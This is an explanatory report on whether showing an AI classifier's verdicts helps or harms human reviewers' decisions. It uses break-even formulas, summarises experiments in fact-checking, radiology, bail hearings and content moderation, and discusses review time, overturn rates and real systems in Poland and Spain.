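Hiding a verdict keeps reviewers from being misled when it is wrong, but they also can't use it to fix their own mistakes when it is right. In the earlier example of 100 flagged posts, the moderator who never saw the labels caught seven of the classifier's ten errors but wrongly cleared 17 posts that were harassment. For those 17 posts, the result was the same as under-reliance, even though the moderator had nothing against the AI and the platform had withheld its advice.

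### The break-even accuracy

Let *a* be the share of verdicts that are correct, *G* the rise in the reviewer's accuracy from seeing a correct verdict, and *L* the fall from seeing a wrong one. Then:

change in accuracy from showing the verdict = aG − (1 − a)L

Showing the verdict helps when aG is larger than (1 − a)L, and hiding it is better when aG is smaller. The two are equal when the AI's accuracy is:

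break-even accuracy = L / (G + L)

In the example, the hurried moderator who saw the labels confirmed every flag. This fixed 17 mistakes on the 90 posts with correct labels, raising accuracy there by 18.9 percentage points. It also spoiled seven good decisions on the ten posts with wrong labels, where accuracy fell by 70 points. Showing the labels therefore improves decisions overall if the classifier is right on more than 79% of its flags (70/(70 + 18.9)). The classifier is right on about 90%, so hiding the labels leads to ten more mistakes per 100 flagged posts.

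The opposite is true for the wildlife pictures that Bondi and colleagues used. With the gain of 5.1 points and the loss of 8.7 points described earlier, the break-even accuracy is 8.7/13.8, or 63%. At the experiment's 50% accuracy, showing the AI's prediction leads to a net loss of about 1.8 points. Even at the 58% accuracy the AI achieved on all the pictures it deferred on, the net loss would be about 0.7 points.

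Working back from averages that Jain and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues published gives rough figures for two other tasks.

| Task | Gain from a correct verdict | Loss from a wrong verdict | Break-even accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife pictures the AI deferred on | 5.1 points | 8.7 points | 63% | 50% |
| Checking the sentences the AI was least sure of | 14.7 points | about 16.5 points | 53% | 61% |
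| Finding the ingredient highest in carbohydrates | about 32 points | 41 points | 56% | 75% |

The loss is larger than the gain in every row, so an AI that is right slightly more than half the time may still make decisions worse. The likely reason, judging by the wildlife pictures, is that people already agreed with the AI on most of the pictures it got right, so there were fewer wrong answers for it to correct. When they disagreed with the AI, they gave up their own answer about a sixth of the time whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better than chance at telling which predictions to trust.

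When reviewers can't tell good verdicts from bad ones, the formula becomes simpler. Suppose they switch to the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements, *s*, whether it is right or wrong. The AI is right in more of those disagreements than the reviewer only if it is more accurate overall, so:

change in accuracy = s × (AI's accuracy − reviewer's unaided accuracy)

By this rule, hiding the verdict makes decisions worse whenever the AI is better than the reviewer at judging the cases. How readily reviewers follow the AI affects only the size of the change. But reviewers who can spot the AI's mistakes may benefit from seeing its verdicts even if they are better judges than the AI, and those who follow it mainly when it is wrong may do worse with the verdicts visible, even if the AI is the better judge.

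Both formulas are also based on the assumption that people who can't see the verdict decide as they would without any AI. This wasn't true of the clinicians who missed more needed treatments when a deferral message replaced the score. When a missing verdict misleads people, hiding it harms decisions more than the formulas predict.

### Hard cases and easy cases

A platform can't use the gain and loss measured on its hardest posts to estimate the benefit of showing AI verdicts on the rest. The Serengeti AI was 98% accurate on the pictures it kept. With that accuracy and the gain and loss from the hard pictures, the formula gives a benefit of 4.8 percentage points from showing the AI's predictions. But individual volunteers were already right about 96% of the time on a broader set of pictures, so even a perfect AI could have added only about four points.

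The loss from a wrong verdict could also be smaller or larger on easy cases. Someone who can see a zebra in the foreground will probably ignore a verdict of "no animal present". Bondi and colleagues found that seeing the AI's prediction raised agreement with it by 4.5 points when people were confident in their own answer and by 11.6 points when they were unsure. But a reviewer who has seen the AI get 50 easy cases right in a row may stop looking, and will then accept almost any mistake it makes. The hurried moderator lost 70 points for this reason.

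The AI's accuracy can also vary within a single queue. In the earlier example, eight of the classifier's ten errors were among the 30 posts with replies, so it was right on 73% of those posts and 97% of the others. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy of 90% would miss that the label is most likely to do harm on posts with replies, which include the football post.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

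The break-even formula treats removing a joke as exactly as bad as leaving up a real threat. A platform that disagrees has to weight the two. On a post labelled "harassment", a correct label can prevent the moderator from leaving up a threat, and a wrong one can cause a wrongful removal. If a wrongful removal is *k* times as bad, then for these posts:

break-even accuracy = kL / (G + kL)

If the gain and loss are the same as for the wildlife pictures, and a wrongful removal is again three times as bad, the break-even accuracy rises from 63% to 84%. The classifier falls short of that on posts with replies but easily exceeds it on the others. The platform would do better to hide the label on the football post and show it on posts without replies, although moderators might then start to infer something from a missing label.

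The harms are reversed for posts labelled "no violation", where a correct label can prevent a wrongful removal. The break-even accuracy for these labels is L / (kG + L), or 36% with the same numbers. A platform that worries most about wrongful removals should therefore require much higher accuracy before showing moderators a "violation" label than before showing them a "no violation" label.

### Fact-checkers who saw the AI's estimate

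*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which hiding the AI's conclusion clearly made decisions worse. Members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the chance that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and saw the right answer after each statement.

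In July 2024, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement. The researchers used these people's answers to work out which cases the AI should decide alone and what it should show people in the remaining cases. In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Who decided, and what they saw | Correct decisions |
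|---|---|
| People decided everything, with no estimate for individual statements | 68.9% |
| People decided everything and saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decided everything and saw one of three rough estimates (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| The AI decided everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decided when confident; people decided the rest with no individual estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI decided when confident; people decided the rest and saw its estimate | 74.9% |

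When people decided every statement, hiding the AI's estimates lowered accuracy by 3.5 points (p < 0.001). When the AI decided the statements it was confident about, hiding its estimates on the rest lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). Nearly all of the loss therefore came from hiding the confident estimates. Letting the AI decide the confident statements raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people everything, and having people decide the uncertain ones raised it by 1.6 points compared with leaving everything to the AI.

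People adjusted too little to the AI's estimate. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The main reason seems to be overconfidence in their own research rather than distrust of the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that people's accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if they had weighed their own information properly, but by only 0.1 if they had weighed the AI's estimate properly.

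People who saw the AI's individual estimates also made less effort, especially when the AI was confident. They were 10.6 percentage points less likely to use an outside source than people who saw no individual estimates when the AI put the chance above 75%, and 7.4 points less likely when it put the chance below 25%. For estimates between those levels, the drop was 2.9 points. The reduced effort only slightly worsened their own judgments. A moderator who sees "harassment, 97%" could similarly look less carefully at the post and still give the score too little weight.

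The version with three rough estimates is useful for organisations that want people to make every decision. It led to decisions as accurate as those made with exact percentages, so a platform could show "unlikely", "uncertain" or "likely" without an obvious loss. However, the rough estimates were shown to participants as percentages, and words might work differently.

Hiding an AI's verdict lowers accuracy more as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was 86.4% accurate on these statements with web access, and predict that people who saw its estimates would reach 83.0%. People without individual estimates were 68.9% accurate in 2024, so hiding the newer model's estimates would lower accuracy by about 14 points. The prediction assumes that people would respond to a given percentage as they did in 2024. The share of statements that the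 AI should leave to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and leaving those statements to people would raise accuracy only about 0.4 points above what the AI could achieve alone.

### Does this contradict hiding uncertain verdicts?

The best arrangement in the fact-checking experiment showed people the AI's estimate when it was uncertain, whereas in the wildlife experiment hiding such estimates worked better. But the fact-checkers gained only 0.2 points from seeing uncertain estimates, so hiding them would have made almost no difference.

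Uncertain verdicts made the wildlife participants about two points worse but did not harm the fact-checkers. One likely reason is how the verdicts were displayed. The wildlife participants saw "AI model predicts no animal present" whether the AI was nearly sure or close to guessing. A fact-checker who saw 52% could tell that the verdict was of little use, and saw no definite answer that might sway them.

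The AI and the fact-checkers also relied on different information. GPT-4o had no web access, while most participants looked things up. GPT-4o's estimates correlated only weakly with theirs, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The wildlife participants and their AI, by contrast, worked from the same blurred pictures and tended to fail on the same ones.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

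A radiology experiment helps to separate these explanations, because the radiologists saw the AI's predictions as percentages, and uncertain ones still misled them. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to examine chest X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

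The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so the simple rule implies that most of them should have benefited from seeing its predictions. Seeing them reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but on average the estimates were no closer to the specialists' answer. Clinical history, which the AI had never used, brought the estimates 4% closer to that answer.

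The average effect combines large benefits and large harms. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' decisions when it confidently ruled a disease out, and worsened them when its estimate was in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without them, but worsened the decisions of those who would have been confident that the disease was absent.

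Agarwal and colleagues explain this by saying that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose a disease appears in 10% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%, while the AI puts it at 25%. Because 25% is higher than the usual 10%, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and raises the estimate. But the AI's figure already accounts for the shadow and is lower than the radiologist's, which is a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, when by the researchers' calculations the estimates should have fallen.

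The researchers grouped the radiologists' unaided assessments by how this mistake would affect each one. They measured how the AI's prediction changed the distance between the radiologists' assessments and the specialists' answer. This distance ranges from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.22.

| Effect of treating the AI as a separate witness | Share of assessments | Measured change in distance |
|---|---|---|
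| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 24.7% | 0.111 closer |
| Moves the estimate the right way, but possibly too far | 53.8% | 0.033 further away |
| Moves the estimate the wrong way | 21.5% | 0.043 further away |

The average benefit was close to zero because the gains and losses, weighted by how common they were, cancelled almost exactly. Each category's share is less certain than the overall result, because the categories depend on the researchers' statistical model of how an ideal radiologist would combine the evidence.

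The radiologists gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they would have given it if they had combined the evidence correctly. They relied on the AI too little overall, yet its predictions still made some of their judgments worse. Telling them to trust it more would have helped when its predictions were confident, but would have made the double counting worse when they were not. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and very few to a radiologist who can see its prediction.

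This experiment used an AI algorithm from 2019. A better one would probably make fewer uncertain predictions, but they would still be based on the same X-ray the radiologist sees.

### A judge who mostly ignored the recommendation

Showing a verdict has little effect if the reviewer rarely follows it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people who have been arrested must deposit money to go free before trial (cash bail) or can go free without a deposit (a signature bond). An algorithm scored each person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the 1,891 cases.

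The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. The share of people who had to pay cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it.

The judge's mistakes are hard to count because nobody knows how a person who had to pay cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because assignment was random, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If fewer of these people received one in the group where the judge saw the recommendation, more of them must have had to pay cash bail. The researchers could therefore compare the judge's error rates in the two groups without knowing either rate.

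There was no significant difference for any of the three risks. The recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions, mainly because they called for cash bail too often, so by the simple rule, showing them should have done some harm. But the judge moved towards the recommendation in less than a fifth of the cases where the two would have disagreed, so any harm would have been small and hard to detect. The analysis also covered only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

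Ben-Michael and colleagues then worked out when showing the judge the recommendation would reduce errors about new crimes. Their policy would hide it in the vast majority of cases and show it only for people with high risk scores and a warning flag for violence. That policy would have cut the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

A later review of work on courts, by Dyevre (2026) in *Man and Machine*, also concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But Albright found that recommendations of leniency made judges much more lenient in borderline cases, so a tool with little effect on average can still determine the outcome of close cases.

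### What explains the disagreement?

| Task | AI compared with people working alone | What people saw | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife pictures the AI deferred on | Less accurate | A plain prediction | About 2 points worse |
| Fact-checking, all statements | More accurate | A percentage | 3.5 points better |
| Fact-checking, uncertain statements only | Close to guessing on the least certain | A percentage | No clear change |
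| Chest X-rays | More accurate than 78% of them | A percentage | No change on average |
| Bail decisions | Less accurate, and harsher | Risk scores and a recommendation | No clear change |

The AI's accuracy relative to the reviewer explains much of the pattern. Showing the AI's conclusion helped most where the AI was clearly more accurate, and did most harm where it was less accurate and people followed it anyway. The X-ray results are the exception, and overlapping evidence seems the best explanation. Showing percentages can't have been enough to protect the radiologists from uncertain predictions, although it may have helped the fact-checkers.

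Reviewers' experience may also matter. In the radiology experiment, participants gave the AI's information far too little weight and their own roughly the right amount. The fact-checkers gave their own information far too much weight and the AI's estimate nearly the right amount. Agarwal and colleagues suggest in the fact-checking paper that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This explanation is a guess based on two experiments that also differed in the task, the AI and what people could look up, and none of these studies varied one of those features while holding the others constant.

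Moderators are in a similar position to the radiologists when they judge the same text as the classifier, and to the fact-checkers when they open a thread that wasn't given to the classifier. A moderator who reads only "Show your face on Saturday and you're finished" and then sees the classifier's 91% score may count the threatening words twice. If the moderator has also read the laughing reply, they have evidence that the score leaves out, and seeing the score is less likely to make their decision worse.

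## What does each design cost in review time?

A moderator who opens the thread under the football post takes longer than one who reads "harassment, 91%" and clicks "remove". Moderators spend review time reading the case, forming a view, reconciling that view with the verdict, and documenting any disagreement. A visible verdict can shorten the reading and help the moderator form a view faster, because the moderator knows what to look for and has an answer to start from. But it can make reconciling and documenting take longer, since a moderator who thinks the post is a joke may stop to wonder why the classifier scored it 91%, and may then have to write down why the score is wrong.

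| Design | Reading and forming a view | Reconciling and documenting |
|---|---|---|
| Full display | Often shorter | Whenever the moderator doubts the label |
| Caveat | Longer than full display, if the moderator acts on it | As full display, perhaps more often |
| De-emphasis | Depends on how soon the moderator looks at the label | As full display |
| Independent-first review | Full length, plus recording an answer | Whenever the first answer and the label differ |
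| Evidence-only display | Shorter if the AI found the useful passages, longer if it adds reading | None |
| Silent removal | Full length | None |

Whether a label saves time overall depends on how often the moderator disagrees with it. If the label saves 15 seconds of reading and thinking per post, and each disagreement takes a minute to settle, it saves time overall as long as the moderator disagrees on fewer than one post in four.

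Reconciling a reader's judgment with the AI's adds some reading time in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing to 34 seconds when it made four or more marks. Images with many marks probably contain more to look at, so the marks may not account for all nine seconds.

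### Marks from the start, or after a first reading

Radiologists use AI in both orders. In concurrent reading, they see the AI's marks from the start. In second reading, they read the scan unaided before they see the marks, as in independent-first review.

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment of Lung Nodules on CT Scans* (2023) reviewed studies of small spots on the lung that can be early cancers. Concurrent reading, where radiologists see the AI's output from the start, was 11% to 30% faster than reading without AI. Second reading, where they see it only after reading the scan themselves, was 11% to 26% slower than reading without AI. Radiologists found more nodules with AI in all 12 papers that measured this, but raised more false alarms in five of the six papers that counted them.

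A later meta-analysis, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, has results in the same direction, but they are much less certain. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) estimate that second reading added 78 seconds per case and concurrent reading saved 11 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant. The estimate for concurrent reading comes from two studies, and its confidence interval ranges from about eight minutes saved to about eight minutes added.

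In the concurrent studies, radiologists found 64% to 72% of nodules without AI and 80% to 84% with it. In the second-reading studies, they found 21% to just over 73% without AI and 38% to 86% with it. These figures can't show which order is more accurate, because the studies used different scans, readers and software, some of it from 2010.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that gives a more direct comparison of accuracy, though not of time. Researchers altered the AI's output in 30% of cases without telling the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI first, they followed the altered output 36.1% of the time. When they read the scan first, they changed a correct answer to match the altered output 33.9% of the time. The second figure counts only mistakes that the AI caused, whereas the first can include mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.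 The extra reading therefore seems to have given them little protection, whereas the veterinary radiologists rarely changed their first answers.

Newer studies that compare visible marks with no AI disagree about whether the marks save time at all:

- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), AI cut the average time to check a brain scan from 179 to 136 seconds. Radiologists found 97% of aneurysms with it and 88% without, and correctly cleared 79% of healthy patients either way.
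- In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), two radiologists looking for the same condition both slowed down, one from 107 to 122 seconds and the other from 89 to 103.
- In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI in detecting colorectal liver metastases on contrast-enhanced CT* (2026), AI saved eight seconds out of 38 when radiologists had to report every lesion, but only one second out of 18 when they reported just the suspicious ones. In the shorter task, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.1%.

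The liver result suggests that AI saves more time when there is more to search for. A moderator reading one short post has little to search for, so a label would save time mainly by speeding up the decision.

### What happens when reviewers are in a hurry

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with puzzles in which people chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and a wrong or second-best one otherwise. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and about half saw a countdown for the session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

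The scores below give half credit for the second-best medicine. Over-reliance is how often people gave the AI's answer when it wasn't the best one.

| What people saw | Time per puzzle | Score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timers** | | | |
| No AI | 86 s | 66% | – |
| AI from the start | 76 s | 77% | 41% |
| AI after their own answer | 79 s | 79% | 36% |
| **Timers** | | | |
| No AI | 44 s | 51% | – |
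| AI from the start | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| AI after their own answer | 55 s | 76% | 44% |

Without timers, answering first added about three seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues note that the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study also took about as long in either order. With timers, answering first added 14 seconds. People who saw the AI's answer from the start saved time partly by accepting more of its mistakes, while people who had to answer first couldn't skip the thinking so easily. Independent-first review may therefore add little time in a relaxed pilot but much more once moderators have a quota.

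The two orders produced similar scores under pressure, so showing the AI first looks better if only speed and accuracy matter. At those average speeds, a 20-minute session would cover about 29 puzzles and earn about 22 points with the AI shown first, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points with it shown second. But a moderation queue has a fixed number of posts, so faster moderators finish sooner with the same proportion of errors. More of their errors also match the classifier's, which matters if the platform uses moderators to check the classifier.

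Among the people who over-relied on the AI most, answering before seeing the AI's answer raised scores on hard puzzles under pressure from 55% to 70%. The others scored about the same in either order and were usually faster when they saw the AI's answer first. A platform could therefore delay the verdict only for moderators who often accept planted mistakes. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers sorted people into the two groups using results from the same session.

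In *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (2026), a study of reading without AI, 39 people read texts and answered questions about them. When they had 30 seconds instead of 90, they skipped more words and their accuracy fell from 83% to 59%. A hurried moderator may similarly read a threat but skip the reply that shows it was a joke.

### When disagreeing takes more work

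Documentation adds time only on some posts, but it can change decisions on many more. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment that found sceptics of AI to be better reviewers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone could accept a figure with one click. To reject one, half only had to click "incorrect", while the other half also had to find and type the right value.

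The people who had to type a value accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so they were about as accurate overall as the others (68% against 66%). The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and time spent.

One explanation is that the extra work raises the level of doubt at which people are willing to disagree. Suppose a moderator thinks getting a post right is worth 100 seconds of effort, and reversing a label means writing a reason that takes 20 seconds. If confirming and reversing took equal effort, the moderator would reverse any label that seemed more likely wrong than right. With the extra work, the moderator reverses it only if:

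chance that the label is wrong > 50% + 20 / (2 × 100) = 60%

The threshold is 75% for a tired moderator who would spend only 40 seconds to get the post right. The football post would still pass if the moderator had seen the laughing face, but a post with a 55% chance of being a joke would not.

Requiring a reason for each reversal would harm overall accuracy less in a queue where the classifier is usually right, because many doubtful reversals would be mistakes. But it would still lower the catch rate.

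Beck and colleagues suggest giving the corrections to a separate group, so that the people who judge the AI's output have no reason to prefer one answer. A platform could also ask moderators for a reason whether they keep or reverse the AI's label. If each reason took 20 seconds, this would add 56 hours for 10,000 posts. Asking only about reversals would add under six hours if moderators reversed one label in ten. Asking about a random sample of all decisions would also take less time than asking every time, but moderators should learn whether a post is in the sample only after they have decided.

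The experiment also tested a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants, which made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, and most participants could expect not to win it. Everyone saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much time the suggestions saved.

### The price of an avoided error

Suppose a moderator takes 55 seconds to review a post without the label and 40 seconds with it visible. The label then saves 27% of the time, near the top of the range for concurrent reading in the 2023 lung review. If second reading adds 11% to 26%, as in the same review, a moderator who judges each post before seeing the label takes 61 to 69 seconds.

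| Design | Average per post | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Label on every post | 40 s | 111 hours |
| Label hidden on 15% of posts | 42 s | 117 hours |
| Label hidden on every post | 55 s | 153 hours |
| Independent-first review on every post | 61–69 s | 170–193 hours |

Sending disagreements to a colleague takes even more time. With 24 disagreements per 100 posts, as in the earlier example, giving each of the 2,400 disagreements a second 55-second review adds 37 hours. It could take much longer if the colleague has to weigh two competing answers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) assumes that settling a disagreement takes 132 seconds, compared with 25 for an ordinary reading. If each disagreement took five times the normal review time, the total would be 183 hours, more than the first review of the whole queue.

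To decide whether hiding the label is worth the extra time, the platform can calculate:

time per avoided error = extra time per post / fall in the error rate

If hiding the label lowers the error rate by two percentage points, avoiding one error takes 15/0.02 = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes, of extra review time. If it lowers the rate by only half a point, avoiding one error takes 50 minutes. At $30 an hour for a moderator's time, an avoided error must be worth at least $6.25 in the first case and $25 in the second to justify hiding the label.

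The size of the queue doesn't appear in the formula, so hiding the label on 15% of posts avoids no more errors per extra hour than hiding it on all of them, unless the platform picks the posts where the label does the most harm. If those 1,500 posts show the two-point improvement, the platform avoids 30 errors for 6.25 extra hours of review. Moderators could use those hours to give about 400 other posts a second review of 55 seconds each, and the platform should choose this option if it would fix more than 30 errors.

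If hiding the label increases errors, as it did in the earlier example of 100 flagged posts, there are no avoided errors to justify the extra review time. The platform would need another reason to spend it, such as getting independent answers to check the classifier.

In medicine, the extra review time can also provide legal protection. In a 2026 study, mock jurors considered radiologists who had missed a diagnosis. They were more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's feedback visible, than against one who had read it both before and after seeing the feedback. Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability. This benefit depends on how jurors see the radiologist, so it would exist even if the second reading caught nothing.

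### Why a faster review isn't necessarily a worse one

Reviewers can speed up because the AI spares them a search or because they stop checking, and review time alone can't show which happened. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), AI cut the median reading time from six seconds to three with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. That could be a pure gain, or the readers could have made more mistakes where the AI was wrong and fewer where it was right.

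Longer reviews don't reliably indicate better judgment either. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors with AI took 10.7% longer, but the length of a consultation did not independently predict whether the diagnosis was right. In the emissions experiment, slower workers caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct figures. On average, people spent 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so a manager could not have used review time to tell which figures needed rechecking.

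Records from real workplaces are even harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a hospital system that introduced AI in stages. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16%. For patients with a clot, the average time rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, even though the software moved suspected clots to the top of the queue. The researchers suggest that radiologists took longer over scans the AI had flagged. But most of those hours must have been waiting time, and a few more minutes of reading couldn't explain a rise of 0.4 hours.

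There is too little timing evidence on caveats to add a row for them to the queue table. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer added little time, but their participants were new to it and had no quota to meet. *Combining structured reporting with AI drastically reduces turnaround times*, an article in Radiology Business, quotes researchers who list the framing of AI output among the questions for future studies.

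An effective warning should add review time, because it has to get moderators to do something they would otherwise skip. If the warning "this system has not seen the replies" appears on the 30% of posts that have replies, and moderators spend 15 more seconds on each, a queue of 10,000 posts takes 12.5 hours longer to review. If review times don't change after the platform adds the warning, the most likely reason is that moderators aren't opening the threads.

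## What do overturn rates show, and how can a team test a design?

The overturn rate counts every AI label that moderators reverse, whether the reversal fixes a mistake or creates a new one. A higher rate after a display change can suggest that moderators are thinking for themselves, but it doesn't show whether their decisions are more accurate. Managers may still be tempted to judge a new display by it because, like review time, it comes straight from the platform's records.

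### Two teams with the same rate

Suppose two teams of moderators each review 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts reversed | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct verdicts reversed | 18 of 900 | 58 of 900 |
| Overturn rate | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| False overturn rate | 2% | 6.4% |
| Errors left after review | 58 | 138 |

Team A missed 40 of the AI's errors and added 18 of its own. Team B missed 80 and added 58, so the platform would have made fewer mistakes if Team B had reviewed nothing. The rates are equal because:

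overturn rate = (AI's error rate × catch rate) + (AI's accuracy × false overturn rate)

If a new classifier makes only 50 errors per 1,000 verdicts and Team A works exactly as before, its overturn rate falls from 7.8% to 4.9%. A manager could easily conclude that the team had stopped paying attention.

Rereading the reversals would tell the teams apart, since 77% of Team A's were right and only 26% of Team B's. But it wouldn't reveal the errors among the 922 verdicts each team confirmed. Someone would have to reread about 23 of Team A's confirmed verdicts to find one mistake.

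An overturn rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate. Even if every reversal had fixed a mistake, neither team could have caught more than 78 of the 100 errors. In general:

highest possible catch rate = overturn rate / AI's error rate

This is most useful when the overturn rate is very low, but the platform still has to get the AI's error rate from another source.

### Why removal changes the measure

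When the platform hides the label, a moderator can't overturn it, even if their own answer differs. In the earlier example of 100 flagged posts, the moderator confirmed every visible label but gave a different answer on 24 posts when the labels were hidden. A dashboard that counted those answers as reversals would show the overturn rate rising from 0% to 24%, although the moderator never rejected a verdict.

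A moderator who sees the AI's label has to decide it is wrong before reversing it, and may want to be fairly sure, especially if reversing takes extra work. When the label is hidden, a slight leaning towards "leave up" or a misread word is enough to produce a disagreement. Hiding the label can therefore raise the recorded overturn rate even if moderators judge posts no better.

| Display | What the platform's records can show |
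|---|---|
| Full display or caveat | Whether the moderator reversed a visible label |
| De-emphasis | The same, but only if the software also logs whether the moderator opened the label |
| Independent-first review | Whether the first answer differed from the label, and whether the final answer did |
| Evidence-only display or silent removal | Whether the moderator's answer differed from a label they never saw |

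A platform can measure how often moderators ordinarily disagree by giving some posts to two of them and hiding the label from both. If they differ from each other on 15% of posts, a 24% difference from the classifier is less surprising. The rates before and after the change still aren't comparable, however. To compare the displays fairly, the platform has to check the final decisions under each one against the right answers.

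### Rates from three real systems

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres had to use a scoring tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Staff could accept or refuse the result, but early statistics indicated that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. At that rate, if the tool had put one person in ten in the wrong group, staff would have corrected at most a tenth of its errors.

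The low overturn rate doesn't mean that staff agreed with the tool. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, attributes the rate mostly to a lack of time, but also to staff's fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same tool, finds that policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. A redesigned screen might have had little effect on staff who were mainly worried about their supervisors.

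The Polish figure may also leave out some disagreement. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. They could have done this during the interview used to calculate the score, when a counsellor recorded the person's replies by choosing from fixed answers. In the scoring described in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a total above 59 put someone in the third group, which had little access to training or job programmes. "The employment agency should find me work" added seven points, while "I need support from the employment agency" added none. By recording the second answer instead of the first, a counsellor could lower someone's score from 62 to 55 and move them into the second group without an override.

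To calculate a catch rate for this tool, someone would first have to decide what made a person's group correct. The tool scored people's "employability" with a questionnaire written mostly by civil servants, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, and the answers reflected those officials' ideas of how an unemployed person should behave. Two counsellors could disagree about someone's group because they disagreed about who deserved help, and no later event would prove either of them wrong.

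In Spain, police use a program called VioGén to assess the danger to people who report domestic violence. It turns a victim's answers to set questions into a risk score, from no risk to extreme risk. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study, so it predates the major overhaul that the Spanish government announced in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

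The auditors' summary in the AI Incident Database describes the other 5% as cases in which officers raised the score. Some of those scores may have been too low, but the figure doesn't measure how many scores were too high. If VioGén underestimated the danger to 5% of victims, officers might have raised all of those scores or none of them. The auditors also say officers raise fewer scores when they feel overworked, so a falling rate could reflect a heavier workload instead of a better algorithm.

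The police can't find VioGén's errors just by waiting to see who is attacked again, because the protection a victim receives depends on her score. Someone with a high score may have stayed safe because the police protected her. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had released no comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

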